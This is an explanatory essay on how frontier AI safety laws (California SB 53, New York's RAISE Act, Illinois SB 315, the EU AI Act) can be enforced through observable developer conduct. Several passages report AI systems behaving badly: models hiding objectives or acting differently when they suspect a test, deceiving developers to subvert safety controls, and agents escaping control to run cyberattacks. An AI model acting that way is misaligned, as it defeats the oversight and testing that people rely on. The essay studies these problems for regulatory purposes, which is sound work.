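# Drafting AI safety duties that can be enforced only through observable conduct

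## What a regulator can observe, and what it must infer

AI safety laws are meant to stop powerful AI models from causing serious harm. They apply to developers, the companies that train or release the models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Illinois has a similar law, and the European Union's AI Act has some similar requirements. SB 53 centres on the frontier AI framework, a document in which a developer states how it assesses and manages severe risks from its most capable models. According to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly, a large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with its framework.

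Legislatures want safe models, but a regulator or a court can check only what a developer did, wrote and said. It must infer whether the model was safe and what the people who released it had in mind. There are three main views about how to draft a statute under that limit. Some would keep the law to steps and documents that an inspector can verify. Others would require developers to reach a standard of safety, whatever steps they took. Others would also make developers liable for dishonesty and for what they intended.

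### Why safety is hard to legislate for

Regulators improve most safety rules by counting accidents. A road authority, for example, lowers a speed limit, counts the crashes and adjusts the limit. Regulators cannot refine SB 53 this way, because they would have to wait for a series of catastrophes. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting tougher law* (2026) describes a catastrophe under the statute as an incident that kills at least 50 people, involves a chemical or biological weapon, or causes losses above $1 billion through theft or destruction.

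Because catastrophes are rare, a developer's safety record is also weak evidence of how careful it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. The careless developer then has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one (0.99 to the tenth power), and the careful developer has about a 99% chance. A regulator would learn almost nothing from a clean decade alone about which kind of developer it was dealing with. The law therefore has to regulate something that happens before the harm, and most of that happens inside the developer.

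Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, observe that much of this information never leaves the company, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security and intellectual property. The gap is widest for models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which a regulator needs facts about computing power, capabilities and use to show that a system falls under its authority, but cannot compel the company to disclose those facts until it has shown this. Even information that reaches the state may not be made public. According to the California Legislature's digest of SB 53, the bill exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public-records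 law, so outside researchers cannot use that law to obtain the reports and check them.

In a pending case filed on 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is suing OpenAI over cyberattacks by the company's AI agents, including a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than the company had made public or outside researchers had found. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. If the allegation is right, the state's best figure came from the company it was investigating. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour and alleged consumer safety violations* (2026) notes that AI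 companies have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

A third difficulty would remain even if the regulator had full access to the company's files. Nobody can yet reliably determine a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do across situations, including untested ones. In mature safety-critical industries, engineers can often show that a system meets a numerical reliability threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot give a comparable assurance that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, and often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output.

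A regulator can set the model tasks and record the results. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes a logical limit to this method. A model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Tests can therefore show that a dangerous capability is present and put useful bounds on things like bias, but no number of clean results proves that a model has no hidden objective.

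How much this matters depends on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test, and the evidence on that is mixed. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that gives models hazardous tasks in chat and in simulated robot control, examined the episodes in which the model's written reasoning was visible. The reasoning suggested suspicion of a test in 19% of single-exchange episodes and 6% of those in which the model steered the robot step by step. Most of these suspicious episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it was suspicious and 39% of those where it was not. Two other open models, whose weights anyone can download, showed the same tendency. Yet suspicion did not appear to change outcomes systematically. In one episode the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct behaviour,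 then poured the liquid anyway. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which ran eight experiments on 37 open models, adds that evaluation awareness has several separate aspects, and that a safety claim based on a benchmark can mislead unless it specifies which of them the researchers measured. A regulator should therefore treat good test results as evidence but discount them, although nobody can yet calculate by how much.

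Looking inside the model may eventually help. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which simple classifiers, trained on a model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Those experiments needed the model's weights, which current law does not give to outside checkers. Asking the model to explain itself is easier but less useful, because its account of its reasoning will be plausible but need not be true, as Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. Their paper, which Microsoft helped to fund, also questions the assumption behind most regulation that the regulated firm knows its own risks and can control them. A developer of autonomous AI may not, and like the regulator it is partly guessing about the model's dispositions.

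### Four legal terms

A process duty is a legal duty to carry out, record or publish specified steps, whatever their result. For example, a restaurant that must record its refrigerator temperatures twice a day breaks the rule if it skips a day, even if no customer falls ill. A substantive duty is a legal duty to reach a standard of safety or care, whatever steps were taken. If the restaurant must serve food that is fit to eat, it breaches that duty by serving contaminated chicken, even if its temperature log is perfect.

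Misstatement liability is liability for saying something false or misleading. A restaurant can incur it by printing "contains no nuts" beside a dish that contains peanuts. Whether the restaurant must also have known about the peanuts depends on the fault element, which is the state of mind or carelessness that the regulator or claimant must prove. A statute might penalise the restaurant only if the owner knew the menu was wrong, or also if the owner carelessly failed to ask the cook, or regardless of what anyone knew.

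The fault element largely determines how much inference a case requires. Intent, knowledge and recklessness are all facts about a person's mind, since recklessness usually means going ahead despite awareness of a risk. Negligence is easier to judge from conduct because it compares what the person did with what a careful person would have done. If the statute has no fault element, the court can ignore the person's state of mind.

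### Three meanings of honesty and intent

People who say that AI law should depend on honesty or intent may mean quite different things. One is the developer's honesty in its statements to the public, customers and the regulator. California, for example, alleges in its suit that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products were. Proving such a claim requires comparing the statement with the facts and, if the statute has a fault element, showing what the speaker knew.

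A regulator must also infer the developer's intent, which can be in question even when nobody has said anything false. A company may run a weak test because it knows no better, because a deadline is near, or because it would rather not find anything, and the test looks the same in each case. Because a company has no mind of its own, the law must also decide which people's knowledge and aims to attribute to it. Courts do this routinely in fraud cases, using letters, payments and testimony.

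A regulator must also infer any honesty or intent that people attribute to the AI system itself. SB 53 already touches on this. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the incidents a developer must report include a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert safety controls. The same statute penalises large developers for materially false statements about their compliance. Proving deception by a model has little in common with proving deception by a company, because a company's employees can testify and a regulator can read its emails, whereas the evidence about a model is its recorded behaviour, which raises the difficulties just described.

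The distinction between what a model did and what it is disposed to do matters most in a developer's statements about its model. "The model did not deceive our testers in any trial" is a claim about events, which a regulator can confirm or refute from the logs. If the developer says instead that "the model is not deceptive," it is describing a disposition, and it may sincerely believe this, be wrong, and have no way to find out.

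### Two ways to read a statute

Judges have to interpret any duty, and they differ over how to do so. A judge who uses purposive interpretation asks what problem the legislature was trying to solve with the statute, and prefers the meaning that helps to solve it, as long as the words allow that meaning.

Textualism means reading a statute by the ordinary meaning of its words in context, without using its general purpose to extend them. A textualist leaves any gaps in the statute for the legislature to fill.

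Suppose a bylaw requires every café to keep a fire extinguisher on the premises, and one owner keeps an empty cylinder on the wall. A purposive judge would find a breach because an empty cylinder can't put out a fire. A textualist may well agree, because in ordinary speech an extinguisher is a thing that extinguishes. The two judges may disagree about another owner, who keeps a working extinguisher on the premises but locked in the cellar.

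### The two-hour test

In a hypothetical case, a developer's framework promises that experts will test any high-risk model before release. When the developer finishes such a model, employees with no training in this kind of work test it for two hours and file a report. The company then releases the model and announces that it "completed pre-release testing".

On these facts, the company did not do what it promised, because the framework specified "experts". Had it promised only "testing", the same two hours might have been enough, at least before a textualist judge. A regulator who saw only the filed report might also miss the breach, because the report exists and is dated before the release. This is paper compliance, which means performing the recorded steps of a duty without the safety work they were meant to bring about.

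Testing by a red team (a group that tries to provoke harmful behaviour from a model) is weak evidence of whether a release was safe. Bengio and colleagues warn that when a red team finds no risks, the risks are not necessarily low, particularly if the team had limited access or resources. Results also vary with who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. Two hours of testing by untrained staff is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe, but it is not evidence that the model is dangerous either. The model may be harmless, and if it is not, a month of work by specialists might also have missed the fault. Whether a developer kept its promise about testing therefore does not establish whether the model it released is safe.

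The announcement was literally true, because staff had completed testing before the release. But it was misleading, because anybody who had read the framework would take it to mean that experts had done the work. Whether it was also dishonest depends on who wrote it. A press officer who had seen only the title page of the report may have believed what the announcement implied, but a manager who had picked untrained staff to meet a launch date could not have. If misstatement liability has no fault element, the company is liable in both cases. If the statute requires knowledge, the company may have a defence when the press officer wrote the announcement, unless the court attributes the manager's knowledge to the company.

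The three questions draw on the same kinds of evidence in different ways.

| Evidence | Did it do what it promised? | Was the release safe? | Was the statement honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Who tested, when and for how long | Which dangers the test covered | Whether events match the announcement |
| Contracts | Whether the company engaged qualified testers | Very little | What testing the company knew it had not bought |
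| Emails | Who settled on two hours, and why | Any warnings about the model | What the writer of the announcement knew |
| Expert opinion | Whether the staff count as experts | Essential: how likely and how severe the harm was | What an informed reader would take the words to mean |
| Witness testimony | What the staff did that the logs omit | What the staff noticed and left out of the report | What the writer believed and wanted readers to think |

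The first question is the easiest to answer because logs and contracts provide most of the evidence. Only the safety question requires expert opinion, and given the present state of the science, experts may well disagree. The honesty question depends heavily on emails and testimony, which are hard to get from an unwilling company. NPR reports that California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety; the company says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

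Regulators have begun to seek witnesses directly. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that New York's Attorney General issued an alert in September 2026 urging people who work in AI to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity, and that the office set up a unit in November to enforce the state's AI laws.

Outside auditors could also examine a company before anything goes wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for independent auditors with deep access to non-public information, who would verify a developer's safety claims and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. Such an auditor would have seen who was at the keyboard during the two-hour test. But a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure"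 to stay on good terms with the laboratories to keep getting work, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports. The expert panel that advised California's governor in November suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to developers.

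## How the frontier AI laws word their duties

In the two-hour test, the developer broke its own promise of expert testing. Whether it also broke the law depends on the verbs in the statute. The developer has complied if the law requires it only to write and publish a framework, but has violated the law if it must also follow that framework. If the framework had promised only two hours of testing by whoever was free, the developer would have followed it, and a regulator could object only if the law required the framework to be adequate, meaning good enough to control the risks it covers.

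Duties to have a framework and to follow it are process duties. A duty to have an adequate framework is at least partly substantive, because somebody has to judge whether the measures would work. California, New York and Illinois rely on the process duties and use much the same text, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as a common template. The European Union's AI Act words its duties around the risk rather than the framework document.

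### Which developers and which risks

The state laws apply to a "frontier developer", roughly anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In California and New York, a company that has started training also counts if it intends to use that much computing power. The scope of these two laws therefore depends in small part on intent, which training plans and chip orders would normally show. Illinois's law omits the wording about intent.

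All three laws target "catastrophic risk", which they define in two parts. The first is the scale of the harm, which must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The second is what the model does in that incident, which must be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something like murder or theft. The statute requires both parts, although the summaries by Jefferson Public Radio and in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* treat a chemical or biological weapon as an alternative to the death toll. A model that could help somebody make only enough poison to kill ten people would not pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense.

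### What California requires

The official text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), puts four verbs into one sentence. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The document has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, among them:

- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, and the mitigations that follow;
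- the review before a model's release or extensive internal use;
- assessments by third parties;
- the security of unreleased model weights;
- the response to safety incidents;
- risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

"Approaches" is a weak verb, because a developer that wrote "we do not currently use third-party assessors, for the following reasons" would arguably have described its approach to using them.

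The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

Any frontier developer that releases a new or substantially modified model must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. In the hypothetical case, the developer would report the two-hour test in these summaries, but it might not state how long the test lasted or who carried it out.

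Other information goes to the state in confidence. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, but not the full text, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm, which means either a catastrophe that has already happened or death or injury caused by weight tampering, weight theft or loss of control of a model. Loss of control that hurts nobody is therefore not reportable on its own, though it may fall under a separate category for models that deceive their developers.

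SB 53 requires developers to keep few records. If a developer redacts part of a published document, for instance to protect trade secrets, it must keep the redacted text for five years. The statute contains no general duty to keep test logs, contracts or internal messages, the records that would show what happened in a case like the two-hour test. A regulator must rely on the company having kept them for its own reasons, or obtain them before the company deletes them.

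Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. The penalty clause covers misleading statements and failures to publish or transmit a required document, report an incident or comply with the framework. The clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that ignores its reporting duties owes no penalty under it. It also does not mention the annual review.

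### What New York and Illinois changed

SB 53 is a reduced version of SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the provisions California dropped included annual independent audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a mandatory shutdown capability, and penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Some of these provisions have since reappeared in the other states.

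Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's four verbs but requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. Both small changes favour the regulator, because a developer that has never commissioned third-party assessments will find it harder to describe in detail how it handles them.

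New York's incident deadline is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, and it starts differently. California's period runs from "discovering" the incident, which invites argument about when the company knew. New York's runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts sufficient to support a reasonable belief that one has. A company that has alarming logs cannot delay New York's deadline by declining to draw a conclusion, because the deadline depends partly on what information reached the company.

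New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with this office and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement must name the developer's main owners and contacts. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file or for leaving false information uncorrected. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the main duties and up to $3 million for later ones. An amendment lowered these maximums from $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes. It also dropped a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

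Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* returns to California's wording, "describes how the large frontier developer approaches", and omits "in detail". It has New York's penalties and a 72-hour deadline that runs from a reasonable belief. It adds an annual independent audit of compliance and requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format so that others can verify claims about models more easily. Incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

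The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this delay for the audits. In practice, a large developer will already have a framework because California requires one.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies to "providers" of general-purpose AI models, broadly the companies this account calls developers. Article 53 covers all of them and mostly concerns documents. A provider must keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt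 a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the technical documentation and the information for other businesses, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and it sets no revenue threshold. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". It must also document serious incidents, report them without undue delay, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on.

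The framework, which these articles do not mention, comes from the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that has not signed must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

Signatories to the Code commit to adopting a state-of-the-art framework, implementing it and giving the AI Office access to it. They also send the office a report on each new model, describing its risks and the measures taken against them. For serious incidents, the Code replaces "undue delay" with deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Its record-keeping rules are also much stricter than the states', since signatories must keep their main safety documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

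The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. If a provider acted intentionally or negligently, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

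| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
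| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for filings | Attorney General; emergency management agency for filings | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty for the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum penalties are much larger in Europe than in the American states. One million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that the American laws count as large. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum would be €600 million. The American caps do not limit a developer's total exposure, however, because all three states leave other laws in force and can sue under those as well.

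### Having, following and being adequate

| Duty | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | EU AI Act | EU Code (signatories) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes, from 2028 | No; other documents instead | Yes |
| Follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | No separate duty | Yes |
| Make it adequate | No | No | No | Not the framework, but the provider must mitigate the risks | Yes, though largely by the provider's own criteria |

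None of the state laws explicitly requires a developer's framework to be adequate. The closest requirement is that the framework describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it releases a model or uses it extensively. The developer judges whether its mitigations are adequate, and the state checks that the framework describes how it does so. California and New York also say in their introductory findings that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. That is the language of a substantive duty, but no operative section makes it one that a developer can violate.

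An Attorney General could try to use the statutes' definitions to require some degree of adequacy. All three statutes define a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a two-page statement of good intentions arguably isn't a protocol for managing anything. SB 53 also instructs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which would help the state's case. But this argument would probably work only against the emptiest documents, because a framework with real procedures that are too weak would still satisfy the definition.

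The EU's duty to "assess and mitigate" differs because it applies to the risk itself. A provider could follow its framework exactly and still breach Article 55 if the framework left a serious risk unaddressed. It could also comply with the Act by controlling the risk in a way that departs from its framework, although a signatory to the Code would then have broken its commitment under the Code. In the altered version of the two-hour test, where the company had promised only a brief test by untrained staff, the state laws would provide no grounds for action over the test itself. Under Article 55, the Commission could argue that the test was not a state-of-the-art evaluation.

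Article 55 does not specify how far a provider must mitigate risks. No provider can reduce a risk to zero, and the Act sets no number or other test for when the remaining risk is acceptable. If a provider disputes the Commission's view, the case will depend on expert evidence about how dangerous the model was. The Code reduces this problem by leaving much of the decision to the provider. A signatory must define in advance which risks it will accept, justify its criteria, and go ahead with a model only if the risks meet them. At least once a year, it must also review whether its framework is adequate and whether it has complied with that framework. The AI Office can challenge these judgments, but it starts from criteria that the provider wrote.

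### From a voluntary promise to a legal duty

SB 53 avoids specifying which safety measures are good enough. The major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily before the law required them, and a company that broke its own framework mainly risked embarrassment. By adding "comply with", the Legislature made each company's own policy enforceable against it without choosing the tests or thresholds itself. This approach is attractive when good practice can change within months. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

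The drawback is that each developer writes the rules it is held to. Suppose one company promises that two outside teams will each test every high-risk model for four weeks, and another promises to test "as it considers appropriate". If each then spends two hours on testing, the company that promised more has violated the law and the other probably has not.

The effect grows with the number of commitments. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has a 5% chance each year of missing any specific commitment, and that the misses are independent. The chance of at least one violation in a year is about 19% with four commitments and about 46% with twelve. Lawyers reviewing the company's draft framework will have a good reason to remove eight of the twelve, even if all twelve make the model safer.

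A developer can still breach a vaguely worded promise. If a framework promises "appropriate testing by qualified staff", a court can decide what is appropriate and who is qualified, and it might well find two hours of testing by untrained employees inadequate. Wording that leaves the decision to the developer, such as "may", "where we consider it useful" or "at our discretion", protects the developer better. A regulator reading a new framework should therefore look more at whether anyone outside the company could show a breach than at how general the language is.

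A developer can also weaken a promise that has become inconvenient. SB 53 requires it to publish the change and the reason within 30 days, but the reason does not have to be a good one. The statute also does not specify which version binds the company before the change is published. For example, a company might change its testing rule on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the new rule three weeks later. The better reading is probably that the old rule still applied on Tuesday, since a duty to comply with a public framework means little if the company can replace it in private.

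Competition and publicity, however, discourage empty frameworks. Customers, journalists and rival companies can compare frameworks, and a developer whose framework is conspicuously empty may lose business. The strength of this pressure will depend partly on how much detail the law demands. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces at the start of implementation.

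California has few formal means of making that choice. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that earlier drafts of SB 53 let the Attorney General change key definitions by regulation, and that the final version replaced this power with recommendations from the Department of Technology to the Legislature. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 and concern who the law covers, not what a framework must contain. The Office of Emergency Services can make rules only about federal substitutes for incident reporting. Unless the Legislature acts, a court may have to decide how much detail California requires. New York's office can adopt regulations to implement the whole law, so it could define "in detail" before anyone sues.

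### Enforcement capacity and federal law

New York has also gone furthest in organising its enforcement. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act. Legal 500 reports that it appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI, and that the office was still looking for lawyers to staff it in late November. According to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), the unit's priorities also include data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety, and it will lend technical expertise to investigations elsewhere in the office.

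The unit's best source of evidence may be people inside the companies. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* describes a confidential portal that the Attorney General's office has opened for AI workers. The RAISE Act has no section protecting whistleblowers, but SB 53 and the Illinois law both forbid developers to retaliate against employees who report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities. That protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who noticed that a test had lasted two hours would have to rely on the states' general whistleblower laws.

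The European Commission has stronger legal powers than any American state because it can examine a model directly instead of waiting for summaries. Those powers took effect in August 2026. A state enforcer who doubts a developer's published account must get evidence through general investigative powers, from employees or through a lawsuit.

The state laws may not last in their present form, because Congress can pre-empt them by passing a federal law that overrides them. In December 2025 an executive order directed the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal funding from states with onerous AI rules. Mondaq's *New York Laws "RAISE" The Bar In Addressing AI Safety* points out that an executive order does not have the pre-emptive force of an act of Congress. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress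 and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling. By late November 2026 the politics had shifted, and Crowell & Moring described congressional majorities that had promised federal action on AI but not yet delivered it.

The states have prepared for this to different degrees. SB 53 gives way to the extent that federal law pre-empts it. It also has a deemed-compliance rule, under which a developer can choose to meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard instead. The Office of Emergency Services must first approve the standard, which has to be at least about as strict as California's. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates state law. New York has a similar rule. Both rules cover only incident reporting, so a developer would still have to publish a framework and follow it. Illinois lets a federal standard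 replace its entire act, but only if that standard also requires independent audits at least roughly as demanding as the state's own.

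## The case for duties confined to process and conduct

Defenders of process duties think the law should, at least for now, go only about as far as the American state laws, which require developers to write a framework and follow it. A legislature that can neither measure safety nor say how to achieve it can still require companies to look for dangers, write down what they will do about them, and then do what they wrote.

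### Rules about planning

The main theory behind this position comes from research on factories. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work they apply to. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or steps. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and lets the firm decide how to achieve it. A management-based rule applies earlier than the other two, at the planning stage. It requires the firm to study its own hazards and write a plan to control them, and usually to carry out the plan.

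American meat inspection shows why a regulator might want the third kind. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not detect bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but the meat sometimes has to ship before the results arrive. The government also could not prescribe one safe method for plants that make everything from ground beef to meat-topped pizza. In 1996 it therefore required each plant to list the hazards at every stage of production, choose the points where it could control them, set a limit for each, and record whether it stayed within those limits.

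Coglianese and Lazer generalise from cases like this one. Performance rules suit problems where the government can cheaply measure the result, or something closely correlated with it. Technology rules suit industries whose firms resemble one another and whose methods are stable. When results are hard to measure and firms differ from one another or change over time, both kinds of rule work badly and the case for management-based rules is strongest. Even then, the regulator has to be able to tell a good plan from a bad one and to punish firms that do not follow their plans.

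A framework duty like California's is management-based in this sense. A rule that set the length of a safety test would also be a process duty, but Coglianese and Lazer would class it as technology-based because it prescribes a step.

### How well frontier AI fits the theory

Frontier AI meets the measurement condition about as well as any industry could, because catastrophes are too rare to count and clean test results do not establish that a model is safe. Chemical accidents, an example Coglianese and Lazer use, pose the same measurement problem. Tests can reveal dangerous capabilities, however, so a legislature could still add a performance rule for those, such as a ban on releasing any model that fails a particular test. American meat regulators similarly added limits for *Salmonella* and *E. coli* to their planning rules.

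The condition about varied firms is harder to satisfy. The federal chemical-safety rule that Coglianese and Lazer studied covered more than 25,000 facilities. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they use broadly similar methods. The industry meets the condition mainly because its methods change quickly, which also counts as variety under the theory.

None of the three state laws requires a regulator to approve a firm's framework, but the small number of firms also favours closer supervision. A regulator with thousands of plants cannot read every plan before it takes effect. Canada nevertheless approves fish processors' plans in advance, while the United States, with fewer resources for the job, checks them afterwards. Coglianese and Lazer expect early involvement by the regulator to help most when nobody can state in advance what makes a plan acceptable, and when firms are tempted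 to treat planning as a formality. Both conditions seem to hold for frontier AI, and a regulator could manage to read a handful of frameworks.

The theory also assumes that a firm can work out how to operate safely more easily than the government can. Reed and colleagues, who doubt that users of autonomous AI know their own risks, add that knowledge is split along the supply chain. The developer knows the model's limitations and known failures, while customers know how they will use it. The developer still knows more than the regulator, which is all this assumption requires, but a plan covers only the hazards that its writer can foresee.

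Coglianese and Lazer also explain when the law should require firms to plan, to carry out a plan, or to do both. A firm compares the cost of planning with the gain it expects from acting on the plan. If planning looks too expensive in advance but the measures it uncovers would pay for themselves, a duty to plan is enough. Massachusetts relies on this in its law on toxic chemicals, which requires companies to plan how to use less of them but not to carry out the plans. If the measures would also lose the firm money, the law has to require both planning and action. Frontier AI probably falls into this second group, because a delayed release costs the developer a great deal while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

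Requiring firms only to act on what they find can discourage them from looking, as the paper illustrates with figures. Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that a study of its operations will uncover a saving of $1 million. The firm will go ahead if the study costs less than its expected value of $100,000. Now add a 10% chance that the study will uncover a hazard that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million to fix, with no benefit to the firm. The study's expected value becomes minus $100,000 (0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million), so the firm would rather not do it. Similarly, a law that makes a developer act on the dangers it finds, without specifying how thoroughly it must look, rewards short, undemanding tests. A process duty therefore needs a minimum standard for the search.

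### "Trust but verify"

A second argument for process duties is that they are a way to learn. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected to rules that were not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to the analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The committee describes a dilemma about evidence, in which early rules may prove useless or unnecessary and late rules may come after the harm.

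Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". Under this approach, the state should rely on developers' expertise, because they know most about their models, but make them disclose what they know and let independent people check it. Major developers left much undisclosed at the time. In a 2024 index, they scored an average of 31% for openness about risk mitigations and 15% for openness about the effects of models in use.

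Bommasani and colleagues support this partly with the history of the oil industry. Researchers at ExxonMobil forecast global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company's public statements called such forecasts speculative. Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments could have made better decisions if outsiders had assessed the industry's evidence early, though they do not suggest that AI companies have the same motives. On this view, a framework or an incident report is useful even when it prevents no harm by itself, because it helps the legislature decide whether stricter rules are necessary.

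The Carnegie study that Ziosi co-wrote applies the same reasoning to SB 53 after its first year. It describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policies and says it should not be the final policy. The study also calls for better evaluation of models and fuller reporting of serious incidents. One of its writers has since moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

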